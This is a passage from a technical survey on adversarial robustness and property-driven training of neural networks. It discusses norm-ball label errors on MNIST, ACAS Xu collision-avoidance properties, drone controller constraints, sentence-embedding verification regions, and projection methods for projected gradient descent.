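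They then show why one radius cannot prevent both kinds of error. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different class, and let x₂ be the resulting image. If the norm does not match human judgement at x, there is an image x₁ that is further from x than x₂ but has the same class as x. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), x₁ lies outside the ball, and the network may misclassify it. If ε is larger, x₂ lies inside the ball, and training pushes the network to misclassify it. The threshold ε*(x) also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, so a single radius may suit only part of a dataset.

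To find such images on MNIST, they took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the test digit towards this target as far as the ball allowed. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

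In this way, 21 of 100 images changed class at ε = 0.3, the standard radius for MNIST, and 37 did at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, which changed the class of 26% of them at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. A separate attack that limited only the number of changed pixels changed the class of 55 of 100 images, altering about 26 of the 784 pixels on average when it succeeded.

At ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels on 33% of the successful images, while a network trained with PGD at that radius agreed on none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses only about 20 images and depends on which ordinary network is used. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, the ordinary network also scored 0% at ε = 0.3.

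Tramèr and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a series of networks they trained with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's labels for the altered digits. A network trained at 0.2 already did worse than an ordinary one on changes of 0.3 or more. Yet a network trained at 0.3 has very little protection against attacks at 0.4. So a network may miss real changes of class outside its training ball without gaining robustness to harmless changes there.

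A network certified as robust can still mislabel images whose meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network that provably gives the original image's correct label everywhere in a ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test images. On their 100 automatically altered images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for many of these images.

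Simple preprocessing can produce such a network. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first turns pixels brighter than 0.5 white and all others black. Since most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, changes below 0.5 rarely alter the thresholded image, so the classifier is very robust under ℓ∞. But if strokes of brightness 0.4 turn a 1 into a 4, a person can read the 4, while the threshold erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs "1".

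Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later tried training for both kinds of example in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. PGD training alone, at ε = 0.3, reduced a network's accuracy on the hand-altered digits from 80.0% to 57.9% but raised its accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 88.9%. Training on PGD examples and meaning-changing examples at the same time gave a compromise, with 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% on the altered digits. Training on the two kinds one after the other worked less well. Each of these accuracies comes from 100 images.

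Newer work reports related trade-offs on harder images. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against norm-based attacks and 18 semantic attacks. Giving the norm-based attacks more weight improved robustness to them, shifted the balance away from the semantic ones, and left overall robust accuracy about the same. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compared two ways of making a network's final decision. The usual fully connected layer detects subtle differences between classes, but a minimal ℓ∞ change can make its accuracy collapse. A classifier based on ℓ2 distance withstands such changes but misses some real differences between classes.

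### What copied labels do to training

As with the pressure readings near the "high" threshold, copied labels are wrong where a ball crosses a class boundary, and they contradict each other where balls from two classes overlap. Balls of radius ε overlap when their centres are at most 2ε apart.

On MNIST, the labels given to ε-balls can be wrong without contradicting each other. Almost any two digits of different classes differ by close to 1 in some pixel, so balls of radius 0.4 hardly ever overlap, but the human study found that many of them contain images of another digit. Almost nothing in the training data reveals this error, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, without the faint grey strokes that can turn one digit into another. At ε = 0.5, the balls around black-and-white digits would all overlap and give contradictory labels, because each would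 contain the same uniformly grey image.

This explains how a network can fit the wrong labels, but not why it also scores well on new test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the good scores to features that are predictive in the dataset but too robust to reflect meaning. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST. Noise of size 0.4 barely changes this count, even though the count has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

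They illustrate the idea with an artificial task, simplified here to two features. The true class z is +1 or −1. The feature x₁ equals z/2 and defines the class. The feature x₂ is also +1 or −1, but it agrees with z only 50.5% of the time among all inputs. Suppose it agrees about 95% of the time in a cleaned-up dataset. A change of ½ can bring x₁ to zero, whereas x₂ keeps its sign under any change below 1. If the network must withstand changes of up to ε = 0.99, it cannot rely on x₁, so it does best by using x₂. That makes it about 95% accurate on the dataset, even under attack, but barely better than chance on the real task.

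Developers who know that a feature such as x₂ should not matter can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by adding small rotations and shifts. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on 500 images made with the automated attack. When each image kept the label of the digit it came from, accuracy on unaltered test digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. When ten people chose the labels, accuracy was 95.0%. PGD training is probably much less harmful, because many of the inputs it finds still show the original digit, whereas the automated attack is designed to change the class.

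Wrong labels also matter on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation.

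Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked images that fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also about 90%, because roughly 10% of the images no longer fit their original label. If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 percentage points that the network loses are due to faults in the test. The share of such faults may grow as networks improve, because once meaningless noise no longer changes a network's answer, the changes that still do are more likely to alter what a person sees. This fits an earlier finding they cite, that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily. They conclude that attacks should produce only images that still match their labels.

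### The case for keeping the ball

Most researchers who use ε-balls know that distance is a poor substitute for meaning. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe robustness within a ball as a highly limited goal that does not match real threats. They still defend the goal because it is precise enough to measure, and because a network that fails within a ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

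Their argument requires only that the ball contain no changes of meaning. Every failure inside it is then a real failure, even if many harmless changes lie outside. A ball that is too small therefore still gives a valid minimum test, but a ball large enough to include changes of meaning does not, because some failures inside it may not be real.

Mangal and colleagues defend certification on similar grounds. They assume that inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true class is constant in each ball. Let F be the network and F* the true labelling. The network is correct on an attacked input x + δ if F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ). Under this assumption, F*(x + δ) = F*(x), so it is enough to check that F(x + δ) equals the original label. A certifier can prove this for the whole ball, so the share of inputs it certifies is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the ball.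 The MNIST network with the 87% certificate could agree with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits because the true class was not constant at that radius.

Their main reply to critics is that nobody can formally specify when two images have the same meaning in general. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless. Tramèr and colleagues prove a related result. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone with one labelled example of each class could classify a new image perfectly by choosing the nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

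Tramèr and colleagues suspect that training for robustness in a norm ball may be futile for stopping adversarial examples in general. Mangal and colleagues, by contrast, regard such robustness as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses, and they cite evidence that it can also improve robustness to other changes and make a network's decisions easier to interpret. Both positions are reasonable if the ball is used as a test and its radius is small enough. The ball is harder to defend as a training target, because Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained at radii below 0.1 ignored real changes of class more often than an ordinary network did.

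The argument that meaning cannot be specified applies only to preconditions that depend on meaning, and some do not, even in security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker may change a program as much as they like, as long as it still does its damage. The ACAS Xu rule for a distant, slow aircraft is simpler still, because it specifies exactly which sensor readings it covers and needs no measure of similarity.

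## Properties over a box of inputs

A rule about sensor readings often consists of limits, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed. If every limit is a constant, the inputs the rule covers form a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each reading. Properties over boxes are the easiest region properties to train for, because PGD can stay inside a box by clipping each reading to its bounds, just as it does for an ε-cube.

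### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft (the ownship) on how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. This was a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017) describes this history and introduces a verifier of the same name, which it tests on these networks. The networks were still among the benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition, run by Ladner and colleagues.

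Seven quantities describe an encounter, and five of them are the network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's previous advisory. The developers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of nine chosen times and the five possible advisories.

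Each network produces five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong one by 3. The scores approximate the expected costs in the table, so the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

### Property φ2 as a box

*Reluplex* lists ten properties, φ1 to φ10. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It limits three of the five inputs, each on one side only. The table below completes the box with limits from φ7, which covers the largest region of the ten properties.

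| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the range in φ7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 55,947.691 | 60,760 | 8% |
| Direction of the intruder (radians) | −π | π | 100% |
| Relative heading (radians) | −π | π | 100% |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 1,145 | 1,200 | 5% |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 0 | 60 | 5% |

This box is not an ε-cube, because its sides have different lengths. If each input's range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the box is only 0.05 wide along each of the two speeds, so a cube that fits inside it has a side of at most 0.05. Covering the box with cubes of that size takes two along the distance and twenty along each of the two angles, or 800 in all. The box itself can be specified with ten numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each of the five inputs.

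Let y with a subscript stand for a score. The output condition is

y_COC < y_WL or y_COC < y_WR or y_COC < y_SL or y_COC < y_SR,

where COC is "clear of conflict" and the other letters abbreviate the four turns. A counterexample is an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" scores at least as high as every turn.

Flinkow and colleagues also translate φ2 into a box, but their formula appears to contain a mistake. It uses 60 feet per second as the lower bound on the intruder's speed, when it should be the upper bound, and leaves the upper bound at the highest permitted speed. The resulting box shares only one face with the correct one. The inequality they give just before the formula is correct. An engineer could catch such a mistake by drawing random points from the box and testing the original precondition on each.

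The Reluplex verifier found counterexamples to φ2 in 35 of the 36 networks it was run on. The paper reports that reviewers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and in all 36 the previous advisory was a turn. Training for φ2 would therefore have removed behaviour that the reviewers were willing to accept. When a verifier finds a counterexample, people still have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

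### What the networks learned from data alone

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the original tables. The networks gave the same advice as the tables 92.3% to 98.5% of the time in states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57.4% to 70.0% of the time in states where it requires a turn.

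Boniol and colleagues attribute the gap to the shape of the regions. "Clear of conflict" fills large, uniform parts of the input space, which are easy to learn. The turn advisories occupy narrow regions with complicated borders, where a small change in the encounter changes the correct advisory. Average accuracy over all states hides this gap. If nine states in ten were "clear of conflict", a network that scored 97.8% on those and 57.4% on the rest would still reach about 94% overall.

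Not all of these disagreements are dangerous, since even giving "weak right" instead of "strong right" counts as a disagreement. Some may also come from how the comparison was done, because each network handles a single value of the time until vertical separation is lost, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they restricted the test states to that value. Even so, the networks did worst in the encounters where the system has to act.

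The same study tested the ten properties on the lookup tables, one for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million states. The results differ from those for the networks.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks tested with Reluplex | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" does not score highest | 35 of 36 violate it | 3 of 5 violate it |
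| φ3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not score lowest | All 42 satisfy it | All 5 satisfy it |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout on the only one | 2 of 5 violate it |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | The only one violates it | The only relevant one satisfies it |

The φ2 result for the tables is hard to interpret. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a diagram that keeps the final advisory but drops the scores, so they cannot have tested which score was highest. They don't say what they tested instead. Property φ1 has the same precondition and limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, and it gave the same result as φ2 on every table. This would happen if they had tested both properties by checking that the advisory is "clear of conflict", which is a stricter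 condition than φ2. The φ7 violations also need careful interpretation, because *Reluplex* stated φ7 only for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies it.

Property φ8 is a much clearer case. It depends only on the advisory, and the table satisfies it in every stored state, yet the network trained to imitate the table violates it. The counterexample may lie between stored states, where there are no training data. Wherever it lies, the property doesn't conflict with the data, so training on both could correct the network without a trade-off between them.

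### From a formula to a training step

Flinkow and colleagues train a network on the data and a property together. The property's precondition P may contain only constant limits on individual inputs, while its postcondition Q may be any logical formula about the output that contains no further "for every".

1. Translate P into a box. Each limit sets one side, and the word "and" intersects the boxes on either side of it. Inputs without a limit keep a default range.
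2. Translate Q into a loss, using a differentiable logic. DL2, for example, turns the condition f(x) ≥ 0.187 into max(0, 0.187 − f(x)), which is zero when the condition holds.
3. Run PGD from random points in the box to find an input x′ where this loss is high, clipping after every step.
4. Add the loss at x′ to the ordinary loss on the training example, and update the weights.

Write S(x) for the box, which may depend on the example x, and C for the loss from the postcondition. The objective is

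minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎∼D [ λ L(θ, x, y) + (1 − λ) max over x′ ∈ S(x) of C(θ, x, x′) ],

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between data and property. For a rule such as φ2, the method uses the label y only in the ordinary loss at x, so it avoids the copied labels that cause trouble in ordinary adversarial training.

Inferring the default ranges from the data, as Flinkow and colleagues do, is reasonable for inputs that the property doesn't limit, but it can cause a different problem for inputs that it does. In the collision-avoidance example, suppose the recorded flights contain no distance below 0.3 and a rule covers distances below 0.1. The inferred lower bound is 0.3 and the rule's upper bound is 0.1, so the box contains no inputs to search. An engineer has to supply the sensor's physical limits instead.

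*A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) identifies two practical problems: balancing the losses and choosing the step size of the search. Balancing matters because the losses can differ greatly in size. In the drone study below, the network's typical error is about 0.00036, so its squared error is about 0.00000013. An output that misses its limit by 0.001 has a DL2 loss of 0.001, which is several thousand times larger. With equal weights, the property loss would dominate training. The software uses an existing method called GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training to keep the gradients of the two losses in proportion.

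It offers AutoPGD, a version of PGD that changes the step size during the search. The step size also has to suit the sides of the box, which can differ greatly in length. In the original units of φ2, a step of 0.1 per input crosses the full range of an angle in 63 steps but needs about 48,000 to cross the range of distances. Scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 helps, but the speed sides are still only one-twentieth as long as the angle sides. Making each input's step proportional to the length of its side would remove this imbalance.

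### The gliding drone

Flinkow and colleagues did not have the ACAS Xu training data, so they tested their method on a simulated drone. The task comes from *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025). The drone is modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. It should glide down the line y = −x, where x is its horizontal position and y its height, both in metres.

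The controller receives two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the two position coordinates. Its single output sets the centre of mass at a value between 0.181 and 0.193. Higher values pitch the drone down and lower values pitch it up. The data come from nine simulated flights flown by a conventional controller.

Flinkow and colleagues trained for four properties, one at a time:

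- Far above: at least 2 metres above the line, the output is at least 0.187, so the drone pitches down.
- On course: within 2 metres of the line and at a suitable pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.190.
- Fast descent: up to 2 metres above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187, so the drone pitches up.
- Smoothness: within 2 metres of the line, the output differs from the output at the data point by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs.

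Each search ran for 50 steps from 80 random starts, or 4,000 gradient computations per data point in every epoch. Training lasted 100 epochs. This search is practical only because the network is tiny, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table compares training on data alone with training that used DL2 or fuzzy logic, in which a formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The error is the root-mean-square error on test data.

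| Property | Training | Error (× 10⁻⁴) | Constraint accuracy | Constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above | Data only | 3.6 | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| | DL2 | 6.6 | 100% | 98.44% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 6.9 | 100% | 98.44% |
| On course | Data only | 3.6 | 23.44% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 10.4 | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Fuzzy logic (four versions) | 10.8 to 11.2 | 100% | 82.81% to 85.94% |
| Fast descent | Data only | 3.6 | 0% | 0% |
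| | DL2 | 12.3 | 100% | 95.31% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 11.6 | 100% | 92.19% |
| Smoothness | Data only | 3.6 | 57.81% | 0% |
| | DL2 | 18.5 | 100% | 71.88% |
| | Fuzzy logic | 21.7 | 100% | 93.75% |

After training, random sampling found no violations of any property, and attacks found far fewer than before. The most striking result is for fast descent, where the network could learn the desired behaviour only from the constraint. According to Kessler and colleagues, the data contain no examples of that behaviour, and the network trained on data alone violated the property at every random sample.

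The gains come with lower accuracy. The permitted outputs span only 0.012, so the original error is 3% of the range. It rises to between 5% and 6% for the far-above property and to 15% or 18% for smoothness. The percentages in the last two columns are also less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of 1/64, so each probably comes from 64 test points. If so, 98.44% and 100% differ by a single point.

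The printed definition of "moving fast" seems to contain another mistake. It requires a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but that velocity ranges from 0.97 to 3.49, so the box would be empty. Kessler and colleagues apply the same limit to the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04, and the experiment presumably did too.

### The drone boxes still depend on data points

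In the original rules, "far above" means y ≥ −x + 2, a half-space with a sloping edge that a box cannot reproduce. Flinkow and colleagues replace x with the horizontal position of a data point x₀, which makes the bound constant. If x₀ lies at 40 metres, the condition becomes y ≥ −38. Each data point therefore has its own box, much as each image has its own ε-ball.

This substitution may change the rule. The printed definition does not limit the horizontal position of the searched input, so by default it can take any value in the data. The box for x₀ then contains a drone at x = 5 and y = −30. The line is at a height of −5 there, so the drone is 25 metres below it, but the property requires it to pitch down further. If the software fixes the horizontal position at that of x₀, the problem disappears, but training covers only the horizontal positions that occur in the data.

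Kessler and colleagues tried to prove the original rules for all inputs within the range of the data. Their verifier, Marabou, accepts limits that relate one input to another. They replaced the 2 metres with a variable threshold and looked for the lowest value that could be proved. For the far-above rule, a network trained on data alone needed a threshold of 46 metres. Adversarial training and DL2 lowered this to 30 metres, and a fuzzy logic lowered it to 27, although these networks had been trained with a threshold of 2. For the mirror-image rule, that a drone far below the line pitches up, the threshold was 42 metres for every network.

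The figures of 46 and 42 probably don't reflect any learning. In the ranges that Flinkow and colleagues list for the drone, x is at most 41.71 and y at most 4.20, so the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and, by the same calculation, at most 41.20 metres below it. If Kessler and colleagues used these ranges, 46 and 42 are the first whole numbers at which no input satisfies the precondition, so any network would pass.

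The proofs at 27 and 30 metres cover some inputs, so training affected the far-above rule. But the proof at 27 metres covers less than a fifth of the positions that lie more than 2 metres above the line, and Kessler and colleagues consider thresholds this large useless in practice. Their networks had a different structure from those in the training study, so the result doesn't show that a network with 98% constraint security would do as badly.

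For the fast-descent rule, the results differ in the opposite direction. Kessler and colleagues proved that every network they tested, including one trained on data alone, satisfies the rule at every threshold, whereas Flinkow and colleagues' data-only network violated it at every random sample. The networks differ, but a difference this complete suggests that the two groups also tested different regions.

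### When every example has the same box

The region for φ2 is fixed, so it doesn't move with the training example. Nor does its postcondition mention a data point or a label. Every example then has the same box S and the same loss C, and the average over the data has no effect on the constraint term:

E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over x′ ∈ S of C(θ, x′) ] = max over x′ ∈ S of C(θ, x′).

The constraint term therefore needs no data. The missing ACAS Xu training data would matter only for the ordinary loss, which could use the published networks' outputs as targets.

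In practice, the average still affects training because PGD finds only local maxima. With 64 examples in a batch and 80 starts for each, PGD searches the same region from 5,120 points. If a random start has a one in 13,000 chance of leading to the only violation, as in the earlier example with five inputs, at least one of the 5,120 starts finds it in about 32% of batches. This is much better than a single start, but if only one example's search succeeds, averaging divides the gradient of the violation by 64. Using only the worst input found in the whole batch would keep that gradient at full size.

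Constraint security also means something different when the region is fixed. If each image has its own ball, 98.44% means that the attack found a counterexample in one of 64 balls. If all 64 attacks search the same region, one of them found a counterexample, so the property is false. Flinkow's software accepts fixed bounds, but the four drone properties don't test how well training works with them.

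The translation of preconditions also allows more than the software supports. It permits "or", which gives the union of two regions, and "not", which gives everything outside a region. The intersection of boxes is always a box or empty, but unions and complements are usually neither. For example, property φ6 concerns an intruder at least 0.7 radians to the left or at least 0.7 radians to the right. The smallest single box containing both parts also includes an intruder straight ahead, to which φ6 does not apply. A user of the software would therefore have to treat the two parts as separate properties.

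### Boxes around sentences

Boxes are also useful when the inputs are sentences. A language classifier usually turns each sentence into a vector, using a function called an embedding, and a network then classifies the vector. Most points near a sentence's vector don't correspond to any sentence, whereas the points near an image's vector are all images. An ε-ball around a sentence's vector may therefore contain no other sentence.

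Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found that this creates a trade-off in natural language processing (NLP). Small balls are easier to verify, but a proof about them seldom covers a sentence that anyone might write. Larger balls include more sentences but are harder to verify. A useful guarantee has to cover wordings that the developers never saw. For example, one of the paper's datasets contains 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar queries, motivated by laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human.

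Casadio and colleagues therefore build each region from rephrasings of a sentence. They alter characters or words by fixed rules, or have a language model rephrase the whole sentence, and then embed every version. The lowest and highest values of each coordinate define the box. Suppose a sentence has the vector (0.20, 0.70) and two rephrasings have the vectors (0.26, 0.74) and (0.32, 0.78). The box runs from 0.20 to 0.32 in the first coordinate and from 0.70 to 0.78 in the second. An ε-cube around the original sentence would need ε = 0.12 to contain all three vectors, and its area would be six times that of the box.

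Even this box contains a lot of empty space, because the three points lie on a slanting line. The smallest convex set around the points would fit better, but computing it is not feasible in high dimensions. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the box to follow the points. PGD can still search the rotated box by rotating each point into the box's axes, clipping it, and rotating it back.

They then asked why training on altered sentences makes networks easier to verify. The extra examples might simply improve the classifier, or any adversarial training might help. To test these explanations, they compared PGD on the boxes of rephrasings with adding the altered sentences to the dataset and with PGD on ε-balls. PGD on the boxes generally worked better. The strongest alterations were rephrasings of whole sentences by a language model called Polyjuice. Training on them made networks easier to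 verify for every kind of region they tried, and the verified regions covered unseen rephrasings at least as well.

The boxes themselves were also better regions to verify than ε-balls, because more of them could be verified and they contained more unseen sentences. Casadio and colleagues compared volumes and attributed the improvement partly to better size and partly to better shape.

These boxes are still local, since each one starts from a sentence in the dataset and the whole region gets that sentence's label, which can be wrong. When Casadio and colleagues had the language model Vicuna rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If its vector lies in the box, the network is trained to give the wrong answer, and verification checks that it does. They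 use human ratings and automatic similarity scores to improve the rephrasings, and they propose reporting how often sentences of another class end up inside a verified region.

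## Regions that are not boxes

A PGD step can leave the region that a property covers, and the search then has to continue from the nearest allowed point. The region's shape determines how much computation it takes to find that point, and whether the search can move from one part of the region to another. In a box, the nearest point is easy to compute and the search can reach every part. Recent work still relies on boxes. For example, *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), which proposes a new logic for turning properties into losses, runs PGD on a box. But a property usually covers a region of another shape if it contains an "or", or if its limit on one input depends on another input.

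### Finding the nearest allowed point

Let z be the point that a gradient step reaches. In a box with lower bounds l and upper bounds u, coordinate i of the nearest allowed point is

min(max(zᵢ, lᵢ), uᵢ).

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, {x : a · x ≤ b}, where a is a vector and b a number. If z violates the limit, the nearest allowed point is

z − ((a · z − b) / ‖a‖²) a,

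which moves z back at right angles to the boundary. Both formulas take time proportional to the number of inputs.

A polytope is a bounded region where several such limits hold at once. It generally has no closed formula for the projection, so a program has to solve

minimise over x: ‖x − z‖², subject to a₁ · x ≤ b₁, …, aₘ · x ≤ bₘ.

This projection is a convex quadratic program. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to search for a network's highest output over a polytope, although the paper's experiments involve only boxes. A solver is fast for a handful of inputs, but PGD has to solve a new program at every step. With the drone study's settings, that is 4,000 quadratic programs per data point per epoch.

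Sloping boundaries also make it risky to keep only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the constraint is x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, and the gradient at the worst input is (1, 2), which points straight out of the region. A step along the gradient projects back to the same point. A sign step of (α, α) projects to a point displaced by (0.4α, −0.2α), so the search drifts along the boundary, away from the worst input. This can't happen in a box, because every coordinate with a nonzero gradient is already at its limit there, and clipping returns it to that limit. In other regions, it is safer to use the gradient itself, rescaled to a suitable length.

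### Combining two projections

Adding the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 to the unit square leaves a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a step reaches (1.5, 0.8), clipping to the square gives (1, 0.8). These coordinates sum to 1.8, which is 0.8 over the limit, so the half-space formula subtracts 0.4 from each and gives (0.6, 0.4). This point is allowed, but it is 0.98 away from (1.5, 0.8), while the nearest allowed point, (0.85, 0.15), is only 0.92 away.

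The opposite order works in this case because the half-space formula gives (0.85, 0.15), which clipping leaves unchanged. But if the limit is 1.5 instead of 1, both orders fail. The nearest allowed point is then (1, 0.5), whereas clipping first gives (0.85, 0.65) and clipping last gives (1, 0.4).

An allowed point can still be a counterexample even if it isn't the nearest one, but using it may move the search away from the worst input. For example, if the worst input in the triangle is (0.97, 0.03), a step of 0.07 in each coordinate reaches (1.04, 0.10). The correct projection returns to (0.97, 0.03), but clipping before projecting leads to (0.95, 0.05). The error stays small when the steps are short.

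Repeating the two projections doesn't help, because (0.6, 0.4) already satisfies both limits. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) notes that alternating projections reach a point in both sets, but usually not the nearest one, unless the sets are flat and have no edges, like lines and planes. Dykstra's algorithm (1983) finds the nearest point. For each set, it stores the displacement that the last projection onto that set removed, and adds it back before the next projection onto that set.

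In the triangle example, the first clipping subtracts (0.5, 0) and the half-space projection subtracts (0.4, 0.4). The second round adds (0.5, 0) back to (0.6, 0.4) to get (1.1, 0.4), which it clips to (1, 0.4). It then adds back (0.4, 0.4) to get (1.4, 0.8), which it projects to (0.8, 0.2). The third round reaches the nearest point.

| Round | After clipping | After the half-space projection |
|---|---|---|
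| 1 | (1, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 2 | (1, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.85, 0.15) |

According to *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes* (2020), the algorithm converges to the nearest point for any finite number of half-spaces that have a point in common, so it works for every polytope. It may need infinitely many rounds to reach the nearest point exactly. With the limit of 1.5, for instance, the error halves each round.

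Deciding when to stop is harder, because the algorithm can stall. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (2020) analyses this behaviour. For example, if the search steps from the triangle to (5, 3), the nearest allowed point is (1, 0), but each of the first five rounds ends at (0.5, 0.5). A program that stops when the point stops moving would return the wrong answer. PGD's short steps make long stalls less likely, because they leave less displacement to correct.

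### The drone's sloping limits

The drone's original far-above rule, y ≥ −x + 2, limits one input in terms of another. Kessler and colleagues point out that not every verifier accepts such limits, and that most verification benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, bound each input by constants.

For PGD, the exact region is easy to handle. It is a box cut by one half-space, and the nearest point in such a region always has the form

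clip(z − t a), for some number t ≥ 0.

Since a · clip(z − t a) never rises as t increases, a program can find the smallest suitable t by repeatedly halving an interval. For the triangle and the point (1.5, 0.8), t is 0.65. The same method works for the on-course rule, which has two parallel limits, 2 metres above and 2 metres below the line, because a point can violate only one of them at a time.

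PGD therefore did not require the constant bounds that Flinkow and colleagues used instead; their software did. Neither they nor Kessler and colleagues trained on the exact region, so it is unknown how much that would improve the proofs.

### Regions with gaps

As with a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1, projection can trap the search in one part of a region. Suppose one input may lie in [0, 0.2] or [0.8, 1], and the search is at 0.2. A step of 0.07 reaches 0.27, and projection returns it to 0.2. Points below 0.5 are closer to the first interval, so the search crosses the gap only if a single step lands beyond 0.5, which takes a step longer than 0.3 from 0.2, or longer than 0.5 from 0. If the steps are too short, the search stays in the first interval even when the loss at 0.9 is very high.

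Restarting near the best point found so far has the same limitation, because a restart crosses a gap only if the random displacement lands past the midpoint. Tong and colleagues used such restarts to escape local maxima, and their method outperformed plain projected gradient ascent on networks with random weights. Starting points drawn from the whole region instead do reach both intervals, although a small interval gets few of them.

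A connected region can also block the search. If a rule covers the unit square except for a smaller square in the middle, a hill-climbing search that starts on the left may stop at the inner square's edge, even though there is a path around it.

Property φ6 of ACAS Xu allows two separate intervals for the intruder's direction. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives them as 0.7 to 3.141592 radians and −3.141592 to −0.7. A search at 0.7 would have to step past 0 to reach the other interval. At their other ends, the intervals meet physically, because π and −π are the same direction, straight behind the aircraft. They are separate there only because of how the network's input represents the angle. A program could therefore search a single interval from 0.7 to 2π − 0.7 ≈ 5.58, and subtract 2π from any value above π before passing it to the network.

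The search can then cross from one side to the other, but following the gradient may not take it across, because the network's output can jump at π. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle wrapped from −π to π. The paper identifies the jump in the input as the likely cause of the near collision that followed. Searches should therefore start on both sides of that point.

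### Enclosing boxes and smaller pieces

Engineers can avoid an exact projection in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Remedy | Added cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosing box | Almost none | Training covers inputs outside the property |
| Splitting into pieces | One search for each piece | The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs |
| Penalty terms | Little | The search may end outside the region |
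| Frank–Wolfe steps | A linear program at each step for a general polytope | The region must be convex and bounded |
| Change of variables | A formula in front of the network | The search is uneven and can get stuck |

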